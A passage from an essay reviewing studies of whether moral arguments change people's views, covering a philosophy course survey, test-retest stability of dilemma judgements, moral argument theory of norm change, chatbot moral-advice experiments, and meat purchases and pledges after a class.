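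A semester-long course gives students more time to consider arguments than a single class does. *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition* (Oktar, Lerner and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 137 Princeton students before and after a course in moral philosophy, along with 62 students who were not taking it. For each of twelve controversies from the course, such as abortion, the death penalty and spending money on luxuries, students rated how acceptable the practice was, how confident they were, and how much their judgement relied on deliberation and on "intuition/emotion".

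The philosophy students changed their ratings more than the others did, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Their views on meat and luxuries changed the most, and their views on abortion barely changed. They also came to rely more on deliberation and less on intuition. Relying less on intuition was associated with a change of view, especially among students who had relied on it heavily at first. Relying more on deliberation was associated with greater confidence but not with a change of view.

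Oktar and colleagues infer that the course changed students' views by giving them reasons to doubt their intuitions. That is nearly the opposite of what happened to Judith, whose conviction grew as she paid attention to her feelings. But the direction of causation is unclear. A student who has given up an instinctive view for any reason will naturally say that her new view rests less on instinct. And because the questionnaire measured intuition and emotion together, its results could not identify a student who had stopped trusting her first reaction but felt strongly about her new view.

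### How stable moral judgements are

People also change their moral judgements when nobody has given them an argument. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one life to save five. They asked again about a week later, changing only the names of the characters. The two sets of answers correlated at 0.66. About half of the ratings changed at least slightly, and 14% moved from one side of the question to the other.

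Good reasons don't seem to explain most of these changes. When 241 of the participants answered for a third time, those who had changed their answers before were more likely to change them again, which one wouldn't expect of people who had thought the matter through. Only 16% said that reflection or discussion had changed their mind about any of the dilemmas, and these people accounted for less than a fifth of the changes. Some of the other changes may be due to carelessness, since people who are paid a dollar to answer dilemmas don't always read them closely.

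Some people who switch sides after hearing an argument would have switched anyway, so Oktar and colleagues needed their comparison group. The follow-up study of meat had no comparison group for its question about opinion, but random changes of mind go in both directions and could not easily have raised agreement from 37% to 54%.

A judgement that someone reverses within a week, for no reason they can name, was not a moral conviction. Only 8% of people switched sides about killing one patient for organs, which most people firmly reject, compared with 20% for the least stable dilemma. So people may mostly have changed their answers to questions on which they had no firm view. Changing such answers with an argument is easier than changing a conviction.

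### Which arguments persuade whom

Moral views also change across whole societies. In *Global directions of change in moral norms*, Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025) tested moral argument theory, which holds that arguments cause much of this change. The theory sorts arguments into two types. Individualizing arguments appeal to harm, fairness or liberty, and are supposed to matter to nearly everyone. Binding arguments appeal to loyalty, authority or purity, and are supposed to matter only to moral conservatives. If individualizing arguments support one side of an issue better than the other, that side has an *argument advantage* and should gain supporters over time.

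For example, suppose that a hundred liberals and a hundred conservatives are each evenly split over gay marriage, and that everyone hears one argument from a person picked at random. Of the 50 liberals who oppose gay marriage, 25 hear an argument for it, typically about fairness. If it persuades one in five, then five of them change sides. Of the 50 liberals who support it, 25 hear an argument against it, typically about purity or authority. This sort of argument persuades fewer liberals, so perhaps two change sides. The liberals now favour gay marriage by 53 to 47. Both sorts of argument work equally well on conservatives, so five of them change sides in each direction and they remain evenly split. But supporters now outnumber opponents overall, so in the next round the conservatives hear slightly more arguments for gay marriage than against it and slowly start to follow the liberals.

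To test this, Strimling and colleagues took 33 moral questions from surveys carried out in 94 societies since the 1980s. They asked 965 people in Greece and the United States which arguments could support each side, and calculated each view's argument advantage from the answers. The larger a view's advantage, the faster it had tended to spread, with a correlation of 0.63. The view that homosexuality can be justified had the largest advantage, and the odds that someone held it nearly doubled each decade. If 25% of a society held it, about 39% would hold it ten years later. Views with an advantage also spread faster in societies whose people cared relatively more about harm and fairness.

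The theory clearly failed on immigration. The view that immigrants should have the same rights as citizens had one of the largest advantages, but support for it fell. Several of the 33 questions are also about abortion and two are about homosexuality, so they provide fewer than 33 independent tests. And a correlation can't show that the arguments caused the change. For example, contraception and rising incomes may have relaxed sexual norms, and people may then have defended the new norms by appealing to liberty because that was the obvious defence. Strimling and colleagues accept that many things affect norms and that people often judge by intuition. Their theory requires only that arguments sometimes change people's minds.

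That assumption has experimental support. Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, gave 375 Americans short arguments on nine issues, including military spending, health care and same-sex marriage. Arguments about care and fairness swayed both liberals and conservatives, while arguments about loyalty, authority and tradition swayed only conservatives. People's earlier statements about their values were a better predictor of which arguments swayed them than their political affiliation was. In the Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*, Jansson compares values to filters that let through only the arguments that fit them.

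We would expect this if Hume was right that moral conclusions need moral premises. If someone doesn't care about loyalty, even a valid argument from loyalty gives them little reason to accept its conclusion. But the experiment measured only whether people changed their opinions, and a person can agree that a policy is unfair without feeling strongly about it.

### Advice with and without reasons

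In all of these experiments, participants who read an argument also learned what somebody else thought they should do. They may have followed the recommendation and ignored the reasons. Researchers have recently used chatbots to check this by giving some people the recommendation alone.

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) describes an experiment in which people got advice about a moral dilemma, with or without an argument. Some participants knew the advice came from ChatGPT, and others thought it came from a moral adviser. The advice influenced their judgements, but adding an argument made no statistically detectable difference. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three studies. In the last, people discussed everyday dilemmas with a chatbot that gave good reasons for its advice, obviously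 absurd ones, or none. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice without reasons, and absurd reasons may have made the advice less persuasive.

If absurd reasons did put people off, then participants were reading the reasons and not just obeying. They may have trusted the advice unless the reasons were obviously bad. People who heard only the recommendation may also have thought of the reasons themselves. Most adults can work out why someone might advise them to tell a friend the truth, so hearing the reason would add little. Few of Rachels' readers, by contrast, could have come up with the comparison with perfume on their own.

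Landes and colleagues point out that it matters whether the reasons convince a person or the person merely defers, because someone who is convinced may come to understand the question better, while someone who defers may not. Martin, for example, might follow Rachels' argument or just take Judith's word for it. He could give identical answers on a questionnaire in either case, and most of the experiments on moral argument could not distinguish the two.

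### What a purchase or a pledge reveals

A purchase can be better evidence than a questionnaire answer because it requires giving something up. A student who wants a burger but buys a cheese quesadilla gives up a small pleasure, and does so when she thinks nobody is keeping count. Her choice is some evidence that she is ready to act, which is part of having a moral conviction.

It is weak evidence about the other parts. In the first study of meat, the correlation between agreeing that factory-farmed meat is unethical and buying meat afterwards was only −0.13, so students' opinions accounted for less than 2% of the variation in their purchases. In the follow-up, students who called it unethical still had meat in 35% of their larger purchases, compared with 50% for those who did not. So some students bought less meat without condemning it, and many who condemned it went on buying it. Schwitzgebel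 and colleagues suggest several ways this could happen. One student might have thought meat wrong for years and only now made a plan to avoid it. Another might not have changed her mind but found ham less appetising after the class.

Pledges are also hard to interpret because classmates may have influenced them. The pledges were anonymous on paper, but students made them in a room full of classmates, and the share who pledged ranged from 5% in one class to 79% in another. One teaching assistant reported that a student stood up and announced an intention to pledge, which seemed to encourage the rest. Some of those who followed may have found the courage to do what they already thought right, while others may have wanted to avoid looking callous, and the number of pledges doesn't show how many students were in each group.

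A lack of change is just as hard to interpret. A student with a strong conviction may not change what she eats because she has a prepaid meal plan, an anxious mother who sends chicken, or a history of anorexia that makes any new food rule dangerous. Her receipts would look like those of a student who had ignored the class.

Researchers could test this better by following the same students for longer. They could check whether those who bought less meat kept doing so when the vegetarian option cost more, applied Rachels' reasoning to something the class never mentioned, such as down jackets, and could defend it to a friend who disagreed. They could also ask what the students felt when they lapsed. Someone who passed all of these tests would very probably have a moral conviction and not just a new habit. If students who had read the argument passed more often than students who had only seen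 the video, that would be good evidence that the argument had helped them make the conviction their own.
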